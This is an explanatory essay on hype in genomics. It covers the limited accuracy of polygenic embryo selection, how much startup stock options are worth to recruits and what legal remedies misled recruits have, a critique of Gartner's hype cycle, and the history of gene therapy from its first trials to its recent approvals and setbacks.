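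| Share of IQ variation in the population that the score explains | Gap between the highest and lowest of ten embryos | Expected gain over a random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7 points | 4 points |
| 10% | 10 points | 5 points |
| 19% | 14 points | 7 points |

A gap of 14.3 points therefore requires a score that explains about 19% of the variation. In a study of 1.1 million people, Lee and colleagues (2018) built scores that explained 7% to 10% of the variation in performance on cognitive tests. Scores have improved since, but they usually predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers, partly because they reflect family circumstances, which siblings share. The table also assumes ten usable embryos and a successful pregnancy from the first choice, but many couples have only a few embryos, and many transfers fail.

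Karavani and colleagues (2019) tested the idea on 28 large families with grown-up children. Genetic scores predict height much better than they predict IQ, yet the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only 7 of the families.

The case for embryo selection is better for some diseases. Lencz and colleagues (2021) estimated that choosing the embryo with the lowest genetic risk score out of five could roughly halve the risk of schizophrenia. About 1% of people develop schizophrenia, so the risk would fall to about 0.5%, and about 200 couples would have to choose this way to prevent one case. A company can truthfully advertise either the halved risk or the drop of half a percentage point, and the halved risk sells better. The absolute benefit could be much larger for a couple with a strong family history.

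In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body that reviews American advertising, concluded that Nucleus had overstated the accuracy of its predictions for disease risk, height, IQ and eye colour, and recommended that it change its marketing, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). Nucleus said it would appeal. The recommendations are voluntary, but the division can refer a company that ignores them to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law. The division judged only the accuracy of the advertisements, not whether the service should be allowed on the market.

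The European Society of Human Genetics has called choosing embryos by polygenic scores unproven and unethical. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics concluded in 2024 that doctors should not yet offer it, and the American Society for Reproductive Medicine took a similar position in late 2025. Their main objections are that nobody has followed children born after such selection, that scores are less accurate for people without European ancestry, and that choosing for one trait can affect other traits. Turley and colleagues (2021) warned, for example, that choosing embryos by their scores for educational attainment would slightly raise the risk of bipolar disorder.

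Kian Sadeghi, the founder of Nucleus, rejects the accusation of eugenics. He said in Coast FM's *Genetics testing start-up offers to 'genetically optimise' would-be parents' babies* that "best" means using the science to reduce the risk of disease and, if parents are interested, to predict something like height. Critics often underrate the argument for leaving the decision to parents. A couple who already have five healthy embryos must choose one somehow, and an embryologist usually picks by appearance. If the embryos look equally likely to produce a baby, even a weak genetic score is better than choosing at random, and its weakness harms nobody. The philosopher Julian Savulescu argued in 2001 that parents have a moral reason to use such information.

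This argument doesn't extend to people who would not otherwise need IVF. *Nucleus Genomics faces criticism as it and other firms promise embryo optimization* (2025) objects that companies are now promoting the procedure to them too. These women would go through hormone injections and egg collection, with some medical risk and a large bill, for an expected gain of a few points on a test. Couples also give up some chance of pregnancy if they choose a higher-scoring embryo over the one most likely to implant.

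The argument for parents' choice also depends on buyers knowing what they are choosing. A couple who expect 14 IQ points and would not pay for 4 have not made a free choice in any useful sense, so supporters of parents' choice have good reason to side with the advertising body. Customers also cannot check the claim by experience. Their child will be at school before an IQ score means much and middle-aged before most of the predicted diseases appear, and they can never compare that child with the ones they did not have.

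## Promises to prospective hires

People who take a job at a genomics company often find out whether its claims were sound, unlike parents who choose an embryo by its genetic score, who never will. But the employees find out only after they have resigned from another job and perhaps moved house.

A young company can seldom match the job security of a large drug maker or a hospital, so it offers recruits a mission (such as catching cancer early), a forecast of how it will succeed, and shares that will be valuable if it does. The mission can reward a scientist even if the company fails, because the work may be interesting and teach skills that other employers want. The shares pay off only if something like the forecast comes true, so a company that exaggerates its prospects to a recruit also exaggerates the value of the recruit's pay.

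### What a grant is worth

Startups have traditionally paid staff partly in stock options, which are rights to buy a set number of shares at a fixed "exercise price". *Stock Options of Adhesion* (Cable, 2025) describes the usual American terms. The company sets the exercise price at the estimated value of its ordinary shares on the day of the grant. The employee earns a quarter of the options after a year and the rest monthly over the next three years. If the shares rise, the employee can buy at the old price and keep the difference. Employees who leave typically have 90 days to pay for their shares or lose the options.

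If a recruit receives options on 0.1% of a company that investors have just valued at $1 billion, the grant appears to be worth $1 million. But investors in private companies usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before ordinary shareholders, including staff, receive anything. If investors are entitled to $450 million and the company sells for $400 million, they receive all of it and the recruit's options are worth nothing.

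In the table, which extends the example, the investors own 45% of the shares and can take either their $450 million or 45% of the sale price, whichever is more. The recruit must pay $400,000 in total to exercise the options.

| Company sells for | Left for ordinary shareholders | Value of the recruit's 0.1% | Gain after paying the exercise price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | nothing | nothing | nothing |
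| $600 million | $150 million | $273,000 | nothing |
| $800 million | $350 million | $636,000 | $236,000 |
| $1 billion | $550 million | $1 million | $600,000 |
| $2 billion | $1.1 billion | $2 million | $1.6 million |

Even if the company sells for the full $1 billion, the recruit gets $600,000 before tax. The company will probably also issue more shares as it raises money. If it increases the number of shares by a quarter, the recruit's stake falls from 0.1% to 0.08%. A stock market listing is usually better for staff, because preferred shares normally convert to ordinary ones, but sales to larger companies are more common.

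### What recruits can check

An investor who puts $50 million into a company can ask for its accounts, hire a geneticist to examine its data and insist on written warranties, while a recruit gets a few interviews with people who want to fill the job. The standard offer letter that Cable reproduces gives the number of shares offered but not the company's total, so the recruit can't work out what percentage of the company they represent. In a survey of Israeli startup employees, 66% did not know their percentage, and only 43% had negotiated the size of their grant. *Taking Stock of Startup Stock Options* (2023), a Vanderbilt law school note, proposes changing US securities law so that employees get the information they need to value their options.

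A dollar figure in an offer can mislead a prospective hire about the value of the equity. *Startup Equity Is Not Cash and AI Bubble Makes It Worse*, by Carta, which manages share records for startups, gives the example of a firm valued at $60 million that describes an engineer's shares as worth $26,000 a year. Carta would prefer the firm to state the grant as 15,000 options, or 0.054% of the company. The engineer could then calculate that, at the firm's own valuation, the grant is worth about $32,000 over four years before subtracting the exercise price, not the $104,000 that the dollar figure implies.

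Many recruits would misjudge the offer even with better information. *Equity illusions* (Aran and Murciano-Goroff, 2025) surveyed people about startup shares and found that they commonly responded to details with no economic meaning, such as the number of shares. The researchers' summary in Harvard Business Review, *When It Comes to Compensation, More Equity Isn't Always Better* (2023), reports that people would give up more salary for a larger number of shares with the same total value. An employer can legally exploit this by splitting its stock, since 100,000 shares out of 100 million sound better than 10,000 out of 10 million. People may think harder about a real offer than about a survey question, but the Israeli figures suggest that many don't.

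Recruits also have only one job at a time. If each young company has a 10% chance of great success, an investor who backs twenty unrelated ones has an 88% chance of at least one such success. Someone who works for five such companies in twenty years has a 41% chance. Walker (2025) writes for Carta, in *The Real Risk Calculation for Early Startup Employees*, that the vast majority of startups fail and that their staff have probably accepted lower salaries for shares that end up worthless.

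### Why companies pay optimists in shares

Economists have long found it odd that companies give stock options to ordinary staff, because the options give them little incentive to work harder. A manager with 0.1% of a company who adds $100,000 to its value gains about $100. Employees should also value the options at less than an investor would, because they can't sell them and their wages already depend on the same company.

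Oyer and Schaefer (2004), in *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees*, tested the possible reasons against data on grants to middle managers. They rejected the idea that companies use options to encourage effort, but found that the data fitted two other explanations. Options may keep staff from leaving, and they may attract the people most optimistic about the company's prospects.

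Suppose an outside investor would pay $100,000 for a grant of options. A cautious recruit might value it at $60,000, and the company would do better to offer cash. A recruit who believes the forecast might value it at $200,000 and accept $150,000 less in salary over four years. The company saves $50,000 and has no financial reason to correct the recruit's estimate. The company can gain this way without deceiving anyone, because the people who join for shares tend to be those who overrate them most, just as the most hopeful investors end up holding an overpriced stock.

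Bergman and Jenter (2007), in *Employee Sentiment and Stock Option Compensation*, looked for this pattern in listed American companies. Optimistic employees of a listed company can buy its shares on the stock exchange, so they have no reason to accept lower pay to get them. In Bergman and Jenter's theory, the company therefore benefits only if its staff prefer options to ordinary shares or if the shares are overpriced. Consistent with this, companies granted more options to ordinary staff after their share price had risen strongly, when employees tend to be overconfident about it. This evidence is indirect, since the study didn't survey employees about their beliefs. Recruits to a private company generally can't buy its shares elsewhere, so the company should find it easier to profit from their optimism.

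The evidence that shares keep people in their jobs is newer. Hietaniemi and Hsu (2026), in *Employee Equity and Workforce Outcomes in Startups*, used Finnish records from 2006 to 2022. When the authorities extended union wage agreements to startups that had been free to set their own pay, those companies cut individual employees' stakes by 10% to 11%. From such changes, Hietaniemi and Hsu estimate that a 10% larger stake makes an employee 2.5% to 3% less likely to leave within a year and 10% to 12% more likely to advance inside the company. The effects were weaker in high-technology industries, which probably include most genomics companies. The wage agreements also raised cash pay, so the estimates depend on correctly separating the effect of equity from that of pay.

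An employee with valuable unvested shares has a reason to stay even after starting to doubt the company's science. Even with all the options vested, the recruit in the example would have to find $400,000 within 90 days of leaving to keep them, with no ready market for the shares.

### The case that recruits are well protected

Cable accepts that many startup employees don't read or negotiate their agreements, but doubts they need radically stronger laws. Startups compete for talented people, and companies use one standard contract for nearly everyone, so terms that satisfy a few well-informed recruits benefit the rest. A company that treats its staff badly may get a reputation for it. Companies also often behave better than the contract requires. For example, a typical plan lets the board cancel options without payment when the company is sold, but buyers customarily pay for vested ones.

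Practice has also shifted in employees' favour. Older private companies now often grant restricted stock units, shares that staff receive without paying for them and that keep some value even if the price falls. Some companies let staff sell part of their holding before the company is sold or listed. Cable admits it is hard to prove that market pressure caused these changes, but talented people have kept joining startups, and some have had "breathtaking paydays".

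Average earnings at startups are less encouraging. Among the studies Cable cites, one found that people with PhDs who joined startups earned less cash than those who joined established technology companies, and its researchers doubted that shares made up the difference. Another found that employees of Danish startups earned less over ten years than employees of established firms. But an American study found that young workers earned more at new companies than at old ones, so the comparison isn't settled.

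Reputation may be a weak safeguard against outright deception. Epstein's newsletter article *Shining a Light on Founder Fraud and VC Litigation* summarises a study which found that founders associated with fraud go on to start new companies with venture capital. Reputation also works slowly in genomics, where a recruit can earn every share in a four-year grant before anyone knows whether the product helps patients. Cable's argument concerns the terms of the contract, and fair terms don't make the forecast behind the shares more accurate.

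### What happened to recruits in genomics and diagnostics

There is very little evidence about recruits in this field. Most of it is testimony, press interviews and company filings, which rarely record what a recruiter said.

Adam Rosendorff is the closest example of a recruit who relied on claims that a company could not support. In 2013 he left his job as a laboratory director at a Pittsburgh children's hospital for the same role at Theranos, which he believed "was going to be the next Apple", according to KEYT, a Californian television station. He quit in late 2014. At the trial of the company's founder, he said he had felt pressure to vouch for tests he had no confidence in, and that Theranos was "more about PR and fundraising than patient care", NBC Washington reported. But he had applied after seeing the job on LinkedIn, and his testimony describes what he believed when he joined, not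 a promise made to him.

The microbiome company uBiome sequenced the DNA of customers' gut bacteria. Elisabeth Bik, its science editor from 2016 to 2018, said in Business Insider's *Silicon Valley startup uBiome raised $105 million* that the science seemed to become "less and less important to them over time". The US Securities and Exchange Commission later alleged that the founders had failed to act on staff concerns about improper practices. Bik still defended some of uBiome's products, and she described a company that changed after she joined. Two other former employees spoke anonymously because they had signed confidentiality agreements. Such agreements may help explain why there are so few accounts.

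According to an SEC order, Zymergen made misleading statements about the market for its main product before it listed in April 2021. The company registered shares and options for staff that same week. By early August the shares had closed at $8.25, down from a listing price of $31, GEN reported. In November the company laid off about 220 people, according to BioSpace's *Zymergen Cuts 80 More Jobs, Parts Ways with Co-Founder*. Some employees therefore lost their jobs and most of the value of their shares in the same year. However, the SEC's case concerned investors and does not establish that recruiters repeated the misleading claims.

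Staff can also lose out when nobody has misled them. Singular Genomics, which made sequencing machines, had granted stock options mainly to new hires and high-performing staff, and by 2022 its share price had fallen below their exercise price. The company offered to exchange these options for new ones because, according to its explanation reproduced in CapEdge's *Why the Company is making the Exchange Offer*, the board feared that the old ones no longer motivated anyone. Staff did better here than ordinary shareholders, who could not exchange the shares they had bought at higher prices.

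Genentech, a biotechnology company founded in 1976, gave shares to its first scientists, and several of them became rich when it went public in 1980. Employees who held Grail shares when Illumina bought the company probably did well too, because the price was several times what investors had put in. These are the cases people remember, so they are a poor guide to a typical recruit's chances. Estimating those chances would require following everyone who joined a set of genomics companies, including companies that closed.

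### What the law offers

A recruit can sue for fraudulent inducement, or being tricked into a contract. Under the California Supreme Court's *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996), the recruit must prove a false statement, concealment or omission; knowledge that it was false; intent to make the recruit rely on it; reasonable reliance; and harm. Andrew Lazar said a Los Angeles company had persuaded him to leave his family's New York business by promising a secure job at a financially strong firm. When he asked for a written contract, the company allegedly replied "our word is our bond". He claimed it had just had its worst results in recent history and was already planning a merger that would eliminate his position. The court had to assume his allegations were true at that stage, and it let the fraud claim proceed.

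California, where 23andMe, Grail, Theranos, uBiome and Zymergen were all based, also has a more specific law. *California Labor Code § 970* (1937) prohibits knowingly false statements that persuade someone to move into, out of or within the state for a job. The statements must concern the kind, character or existence of the work, how long it will last, the pay, housing or sanitary conditions, or a labour dispute. Legislators passed the law to protect migrant workers, but courts apply it to other employees too. According to the Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 2710. Solicitation of Employee by Misrepresentation* (2025), the worker must actually have changed residence, though even a two-week move can count. A violation is a misdemeanour, and the worker can recover double damages.

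Section 970 easily covers false claims about pay or job security. It fits a false claim that the company's test works less well, although a laboratory director could argue that such a claim concerned the character of the work. Someone who changes employers without moving house can't use section 970 but can still sue for fraud.

Employers often reply that the recruit signed an "at-will" contract, which either side can end at any time, but this defence does not always succeed. Proskauer's *White v. Smule, Inc* (2022), a law firm's case note, describes a man who moved from Washington State to San Francisco and lost his job five months later, when the company decided to move the position to Bulgaria. An appeal court ruled that at-will employment alone did not defeat his section 970 claim. In another case, a business development executive who left his own firm for a startup offering a $50,000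 salary, commission and options later won a fraud claim over its promises about pay. The jury awarded him $556,446, of which $226,446 was for fraud, according to Midpage's *Lacagnina v. Comprehend Systems, Inc* (2018). The trial judge threw out the fraud award, but an appeal court restored it.

Former employees who paid for their shares may also have a claim as investors, but a company may leave them out when it compensates other investors. When the insurance and software startup Zenefits compensated investors for misleading information in 2016, it excluded former staff who had already exercised their options. Lawyers told Fortune that these people probably had grounds to demand their money back (*Will Ex-Zenefits Employees Sue the Company*, 2016).

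Proving that the employer knew a statement was false can be the hardest part of such a claim. Daniel Howard, a technical writer, joined the software company Tanium in 2016 after a manager told him that its shares had a current market value of $5. A recent tax valuation had put them at $2.01. In *Howard v. Tanium, Inc*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that a jury could find the $5 figure to be a false statement of fact. Howard still lost, because the manager had relied on the price investors last paid and had not known about the lower valuation. Tanium later offered to buy employees' shares for between $10 and $12.95, at least double the figure that Howard called inflated.

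## What happens after disappointment

Investors whose shares have fallen, and funders of research that produced little, often hear that a slump is a normal stage and that recovery comes next. This claim is usually based on Gartner's hype cycle.

Jackie Fenn, a Gartner analyst, introduced the curve in the 1995 report *When to Leap on the Hype Cycle*. According to the blogger David Gerard, Fenn adapted a graph from a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick, who had noticed that publicity for a new computing technology peaks well before companies can use it. Fosdick was advising computer departments on how to tell which technologies would last, and didn't assume they all would.

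Linden and Fenn (2003) wrote in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, the company's own explanation of the model, that "most technologies will inevitably progress" through overenthusiasm and disillusionment, because human attitudes stay the same whatever the technology. They also described what buyers and investors should expect at each of the five stages.

| Stage | What Linden and Fenn expected |
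|---|---|
| Technology trigger (now "innovation trigger") | Publicity and laboratory prototypes, but usually no usable product |
| Peak of inflated expectations | Expensive first products, many startups, and early investors thinking about selling |
| Trough of disillusionment | Public failures, mergers and closures, with under 5% of likely users on board |
| Slope of enlightenment | Better second and third versions, and trials by more companies, though the most cautious still hold back |
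| Plateau of productivity | About 30% of likely users have adopted the technology or are doing so |

Gartner's analysts decide by consensus where each technology belongs on the curve. The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'* reports that they consider stock market activity, media mentions and clients' enquiries. Linden and Fenn explain that the amount of hype matters most in the early stages, while performance and adoption matter more later. The curve therefore mostly tracks publicity at first and use later. A technology that climbs the later slope has found users, but it may never regain the expectations it lost.

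Gartner has also been vague about timing, giving ranges so wide that hardly any technology could count as late. Linden and Fenn allowed two to four years for fast technologies, five to eight for normal ones and one or two decades for slow ones. Gartner now says that three to five years is common and that some innovations "fall off along the way". Mark Raskino, who wrote a book about the model with Fenn, told the Irish Times that a cycle can last from 10 to 30 years.

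The 2003 explanation also allows for many exceptions. Some fast technologies, such as text messaging, skip the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies, such as biometrics, keep cycling between enthusiasm and disappointment. "Ghost" technologies work but attract too few users, and "extinct" ones lose to a competitor before they reach the plateau. The categories are sensible, but together they cover almost any history a technology could have. Finding out whether the standard path is common requires counting how many technologies follow it.

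### How many technologies follow the curve

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, followed 46 energy technologies through Gartner's charts from 2003 to 2009. For tidal power, solar panels and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it, they compared the charts with the number of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticised Gartner's method and recommended a mathematical model so that analysts could base their placements on measurements. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own databases and found inconsistencies in its reports. They thought researchers should keep looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries, though not necessarily with Gartner's model.

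In *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, The Economist (2024) drew on decades of Gartner's placements and its own calculations, and found that only about a fifth of breakthrough technologies went from excitement through disappointment to widespread use. About six in ten of those that fell into the trough never came out. These figures imply that of every 100 technologies, about 20 complete the curve, 30 fall into the trough and stay there, and 50 never enter it. Some of those 50, such as cloud computing, gain users steadily.

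These estimates are rough because they rely on the same placements that Steinert and his co-authors found unreliable, and because Gartner chooses technologies that are already attracting attention. But the count would have to be badly wrong for "most technologies" to be right.

A technology can also lose publicity while work on it continues. German-language newspapers promoted stationary fuel cells, which generate electricity and heat for buildings, most heavily around 2001. That year the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* ran 120 articles about fuel cells, compared with 170 about the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, in 1997. Expectations then fell sharply. In 2002 Siemens and several utilities gave up a project to combine a fuel cell with a small gas turbine because nobody sold a suitable turbine. But researchers who compared the coverage with development work found that the work was largely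 unaffected, and the European Union later assigned an extra €2.8 billion to hydrogen and fuel cell projects.

Researchers who studied fuel cells gave two reasons for this. First, people had lowered their forecasts for the technology but still believed in the wider goals behind it, such as a cleaner energy supply. Second, during the hype, earlier promises had turned into funded programmes and regular conferences, which continued after newspapers lost interest. The second reason fits van Lente's account of how promises become requirements.

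In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) later compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance at less extreme cold than earlier materials needed. The three hypes had very different shapes. A field's ability to cope with disappointment depended partly on how expectations at different levels affected one another, as the fuel cell case also suggests. Three cases are too few to predict which fields will recover.

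### Always in the trough

Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, could find no one who had reviewed Gartner's old charts, so he reviewed twenty years of them in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). The first chart, from 1995, included a programming method that is now used everywhere; speech recognition, which took decades longer than expected; and "emergent computing", which most people have never heard of. Gerard quotes Mullany's conclusion that the typical technology does not follow the curve, and that people think it does because they remember the successes.

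Studying only technologies in use today creates survivorship bias. Several of them, such as railways and the internet, went through a slump and recovered, but technologies that never recovered are missing from the sample.

The bias also makes the curve a convenient excuse. Gerard notes that Bitcoin promoters often cite the curve when prices or interest fall. A slump looks the same whether or not the technology will recover, so the backers of any failed technology can say it is in its trough, and nobody can prove them wrong unless they give a date for the recovery.

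However, the time a technology has spent in the trough is some evidence of whether it will recover. Suppose that 100 technologies are in the trough and that 40 will eventually recover, as the Economist's figures suggest, with the recoveries spread evenly over ten years. After five years, 20 have recovered and only 20 of the remaining 80 ever will, so each one's chance has dropped from 40% to 25%. After eight years it is 8 out of 68, or 12%. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but the chance falls every year if any recovery would have to happen by some deadline.

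Fosdick suggested a better test, looking for early users who could say "it works, because it worked for us". Genomics companies such as GeneDx passed, since doctors were ordering more of their genetic tests even while investors were losing money.

### Gene therapy's first wave

Gene therapy is the best example in genetic medicine of a field that recovered after a serious failure. In gene therapy, doctors put DNA into a patient's cells, usually inside a virus altered so that it can't multiply. They can put the virus into the body directly, or remove some of the patient's cells, treat them in a laboratory and return them. Scientists proposed the idea in the 1970s, long before anyone could sequence a human genome.

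In September 1990, a team at the NIH treated Ashanti DeSilva, a four-year-old with an inherited immune disease called ADA deficiency. They removed some of her white blood cells, used a virus to add a working copy of the missing gene, and returned the cells to her blood. Her health improved, but she was also receiving a drug that replaced the missing enzyme, so the team couldn't tell how much the gene had helped.

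Enthusiasm spread quickly. *Expectations and beliefs in science communication*, which compares British, Danish and German writing from the early 1990s, finds that over-optimism was stronger in some of these countries than in others. In the United States, the NIH was spending about $200 million a year on gene therapy by 1995, and its review committee had approved more than 100 trials.

In 1995 Harold Varmus, then director of the NIH, asked a panel led by the geneticists Stuart Orkin and Arno Motulsky to assess gene therapy research. The panel reported in December that no trial had yet definitively shown that gene therapy worked. It wrote that researchers and their sponsors had oversold their findings and made the field seem more advanced than it was. It recommended more basic research, especially into better ways of getting genes into cells. The panel supported gene therapy as a long-term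 goal, which makes its criticism more persuasive.

Trials continued to multiply. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, who was 18, joined a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He had a liver disease that prevents the body from clearing ammonia, but diet and drugs controlled it. The researchers hoped eventually to treat babies with the fatal form, and he volunteered knowing he was unlikely to benefit. The researchers injected a high dose of an altered adenovirus, a relative of the viruses that cause colds, into an artery leading to his liver. His immune system reacted violently, and he died four days later.

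The FDA then found that the researchers had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier patients, and had treated Gelsinger although his ammonia level was above the trial's limit. The consent form he signed did not mention that monkeys had died after receiving a similar treatment. James Wilson, who led the institute running the trial, had founded a company with a financial interest in the research. When the NIH asked other teams about their own adenovirus trials, they sent in hundreds of overdue reports of serious side effects. Withholding reports of harm went beyond hype because it deprived volunteers and regulators of information they needed.

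The first clear success of gene therapy came seven months after Gelsinger's death. In April 2000 Alain Fischer, Marina Cavazzana-Calvo and their colleagues in Paris reported that they had restored the immune systems of infants with SCID-X1, who would otherwise have needed a bone marrow transplant or died early. A London team had similar results. The children had not received any other treatment that could explain their recovery.

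Starting in 2002, some of the children developed leukaemia. The virus had inserted the new gene at unpredictable places in their DNA, and in several cases this switched on a nearby gene that drives cancer. Five of the 20 infants in the two trials developed leukaemia within about six years, and one died. Most of the others had working immune systems. In January 2003, the FDA paused 27 American trials that used similar viruses in blood stem cells.

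### The recovery and its costs

Researchers spent the next decade on the problem that the 1995 panel had identified. Many switched to adeno-associated virus, which despite its name is a different virus from the adenovirus that killed Gelsinger and rarely inserts its DNA into the patient's. For blood cells, they turned to viruses less likely to activate cancer genes. This work had no fixed end date, and being in a trough did not guarantee that it would succeed.

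Europe approved its first gene therapy, Glybera, in 2012, for a rare disorder that prevents the body from breaking down fat. The United States approved its first in 2017. This was Kymriah, which alters a leukaemia patient's immune cells so that they attack the cancer. Luxturna, for an inherited form of blindness, followed later that year. Estimates of the number of treatments approved by 2023 vary with the definition. *Promises Past and Future* (Hilberg, Kleinhout-Vliek and colleagues, 2025) cites one count of 22 gene therapies and another of more than 100, which includes cell and RNA treatments.

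Some of the benefits are large. Zolgensma treats spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles. In its first trial, all 15 infants were alive at 20 months without permanent help from a ventilator, compared with 8% of similar babies in earlier records. The trial was small and had no comparison group, but a difference that large is very hard to explain unless the treatment worked. In a randomised trial of Luxturna, after a year, 13 of 20 treated patients could get through an obstacle course in the dimmest light, and none of the untreated patients could.

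The commercial recovery has been much weaker. Glybera's maker withdrew it after finding only one paying patient. Bluebird Bio, an American company that developed three gene therapies, pulled out of Europe in 2021 because health systems would not pay its prices upfront. By September 2022, its shares had fallen more than 94% from their 2018 high, even though the FDA had just approved its second product. In 2025 two private equity firms bought the company for a tiny fraction of its earlier value. That year Pfizer also stopped selling Beqvez, a treatment for the bleeding disorder haemophilia B, less than a year after its American approval and before any patient had received it commercially.

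Very high prices are part of the problem. Zolgensma cost £1.7 million in Britain, and Hemgenix, a haemophilia treatment, cost $3.5 million in the United States. Companies argue that a single dose can replace decades of other care. That is true only if the effect lasts and patients need no further treatment, and most of these therapies have not been in use long enough to know. A company treating a rare disease also has few customers, and it loses each one it cures.

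Serious harm to patients has also continued. In 2025 the FDA restricted the use of Skysona, Bluebird's treatment for a fatal brain disease in boys, after 10 of the 67 boys in its trials developed blood cancer. The agency approved Elevidys, Sarepta's treatment for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne, in 2023. A larger trial missed its main goal that autumn, but in 2024 a senior official overruled the agency's reviewers and widened the approval to nearly all patients aged four or over. In 2025 two teenagers who could no longer walk died of liver failure after receiving the drug, and the FDA then limited it to patients who can walk. In January 2026 the agency halted two trials by another company, Regenxbio, after doctors found a brain tumour in a child treated about four years earlier.

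Skysona may still be worth the risk for a boy who has no suitable bone marrow donor, because the untreated disease is fatal. Elevidys is harder to justify because its benefit remains uncertain.

In February 2025 doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby, KJ Muldoon, a treatment they had designed for him, using a gene editor that corrects a single DNA letter. The treatment took about six months to make. KJ had a disease closely related to Gelsinger's, in which ammonia builds up in the blood. After three doses he could eat more protein and needed less medicine. One patient followed for a short time can't show that the treatment will last, but the result is a striking change from Gelsinger's case, which involved the same city and the same group of diseases.

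Gene therapy has recovered for a limited set of diseases, mostly those with a single genetic cause, along with some blood cancers. The first American approval came 27 years after DeSilva's treatment, and by then many of the original companies had closed or abandoned the field. A prediction of recovery made in 2003 would have been right, but of little use to an investor or a patient without a date and a list of diseases.

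### Coverage that did not cool

If expectations settled at a realistic level after a slump, newspaper articles about gene therapy should have become more measured by the 2020s. Hilberg and colleagues tested this by searching three British and three American newspapers for articles on gene therapy published between January 2020 and April 2023. After removing duplicates and irrelevant pieces, they had 176 articles, 69 British and 107 American. Two of the researchers read every article twice and compared what they said about safety, effectiveness, profit and access with the promises made around the June 2000 genome announcement.

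Coverage of gene therapy was overwhelmingly positive, and articles usually described past deaths and failed trials as obstacles that scientists had since overcome. In April 2021 *USA Today* reported that experts thought gene therapies could be available within a few years for sickle cell disease, Huntington's, ALS, Parkinson's and some forms of heart disease. The FDA approved two for sickle cell disease in December 2023, but by the end of 2025 it had approved none for Huntington's, ALS or Parkinson's.

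Journalists were most sceptical about access. Gina Kolata of the *New York Times* wrote about two families, each with two daughters who had sickle cell disease. The daughters in one family got into clinical trials and were free of symptoms, while those in the other were still waiting. But articles about scientific progress or investment rarely discussed whether patients could get the treatments. Readers of the business pages might therefore learn that a therapy was promising but not that health systems were refusing to buy it.

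The study has limits. Hilberg and colleagues did not analyse the articles from 2000 in the same way, so they can't say exactly how much the tone changed. Newspapers also tend to cover new treatments when there is good news, and there was plenty by 2020. Most of the worst recent setbacks came after the sample ended, but the sample period included Bluebird's withdrawal from Europe and the collapse of its share price, so reporters had some reasons for caution.

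Investors, meanwhile, had become much less optimistic, as Bluebird's share price shows. A single curve of "expectations" can't describe both investors and newspaper readers. Investors lose money when a forecast fails and can sell within minutes, while readers lose very little and may never hear of the failure. Parents of a sick child differ from both groups, because they may reasonably pursue a treatment with a small chance of success if the alternative is worse.

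### Promises that narrow

Some promises are scaled back after disappointment rather than abandoned. Around 2000, British policy on genomics focused mainly on common diseases. The government and research charities planned UK Biobank, and ministers expected doctors to use its findings to choose drugs and treatments for ordinary patients. Sturdy notes that specialists in rare disease received some extra money in 2003, but mainly so that their laboratories could handle the many tests that officials expected from research on common diseases.

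When genome-wide studies found mostly weak effects, many supporters stopped forecasting a medical revolution and began to stress what scientists had learned from the studies about the biology of disease. Government interest moved to hospital clinics. The 100,000 Genomes Project, announced in 2012, was for patients with cancer and rare diseases, and its publicity hardly mentioned common illnesses. Its promised benefits were also due much sooner than those of the earlier programme.

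Ministers at first talked mostly about cancer, citing experts who thought genomics could greatly reduce premature cancer deaths within a generation. Targeted treatments helped some patients a great deal, particularly those with certain blood cancers, but Sturdy finds that the overall effect on survival has been limited. By 2017 officials had shifted their emphasis again, towards rare diseases, where they had better results to report. In one study that began in 2011, researchers analysed the DNA of 12,000 children with severe, unexplained developmental disorders and diagnosed around 40% of them. They also identified more than 30 conditions that nobody had described before.

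Narrowing a promise in this way can be an honest response to evidence. It looks like recovery on Gartner's curve, and Linden and Fenn say that some technologies succeed only in a niche. But most people who heard the first promise do not benefit from the second. A patient with diabetes who was told in 2000 to expect better treatment gains nothing from a faster diagnosis for a child with a rare disorder, however valuable that diagnosis is. Sturdy points out that even for rare diseases, far more patients have received a diagnosis than an effective treatment.

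The economic promise of genomics did not shrink as the medical promise did. From the early 2000s, UK governments of different parties argued that opening the health service to commercial research would bring investment and jobs as well as better care. Genomics England signed a £78 million sequencing contract with Illumina in 2014, and Illumina agreed to invest around £160 million in return. Economic goals can keep a programme going when its medical results are modest, because officials can count a new laboratory or an industry partnership as a success whether or not patients benefit.

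The broader medical promise also survived. Sturdy notes that the government still supports UK Biobank partly to evaluate polygenic scores, and has shown renewed interest in their commercial use. The planned pilots for heart disease and drug-response testing return English policy to the common diseases that policymakers had largely stopped discussing by 2012, although the evidence that polygenic scores help ordinary patients is still weak.

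### Successor fields

Sometimes people move their hopes to a new field. Epigenetics is the study of changes that affect which genes a cell uses without altering the DNA sequence, such as the chemical tags that Grail's cancer test reads. The field was already decades old when the genome project ended, but it became much more popular afterward, when sequences alone explained less than many people had hoped. Meloni and Testa (2014), in *Scrutinizing the epigenetics revolution*, report that the number of publications with "epigenetic" in the title rose tenfold in about a decade. Governments and research agencies funded large projects to map the epigenome, the full set of these changes across the genome, and some writers announced a "decade of the epigenome".

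After genes turned out to be a poor guide to most people's health, epigenetics seemed more promising, because epigenetic changes could in principle record the effects of diet, stress and pollution, and might be reversible. *Time* magazine told readers that their DNA was not their destiny. Reliv, a nutritional supplement company, advertised a soy extract with the slogan "You to SuperYou" and claimed that customers could direct their DNA through nutrition.

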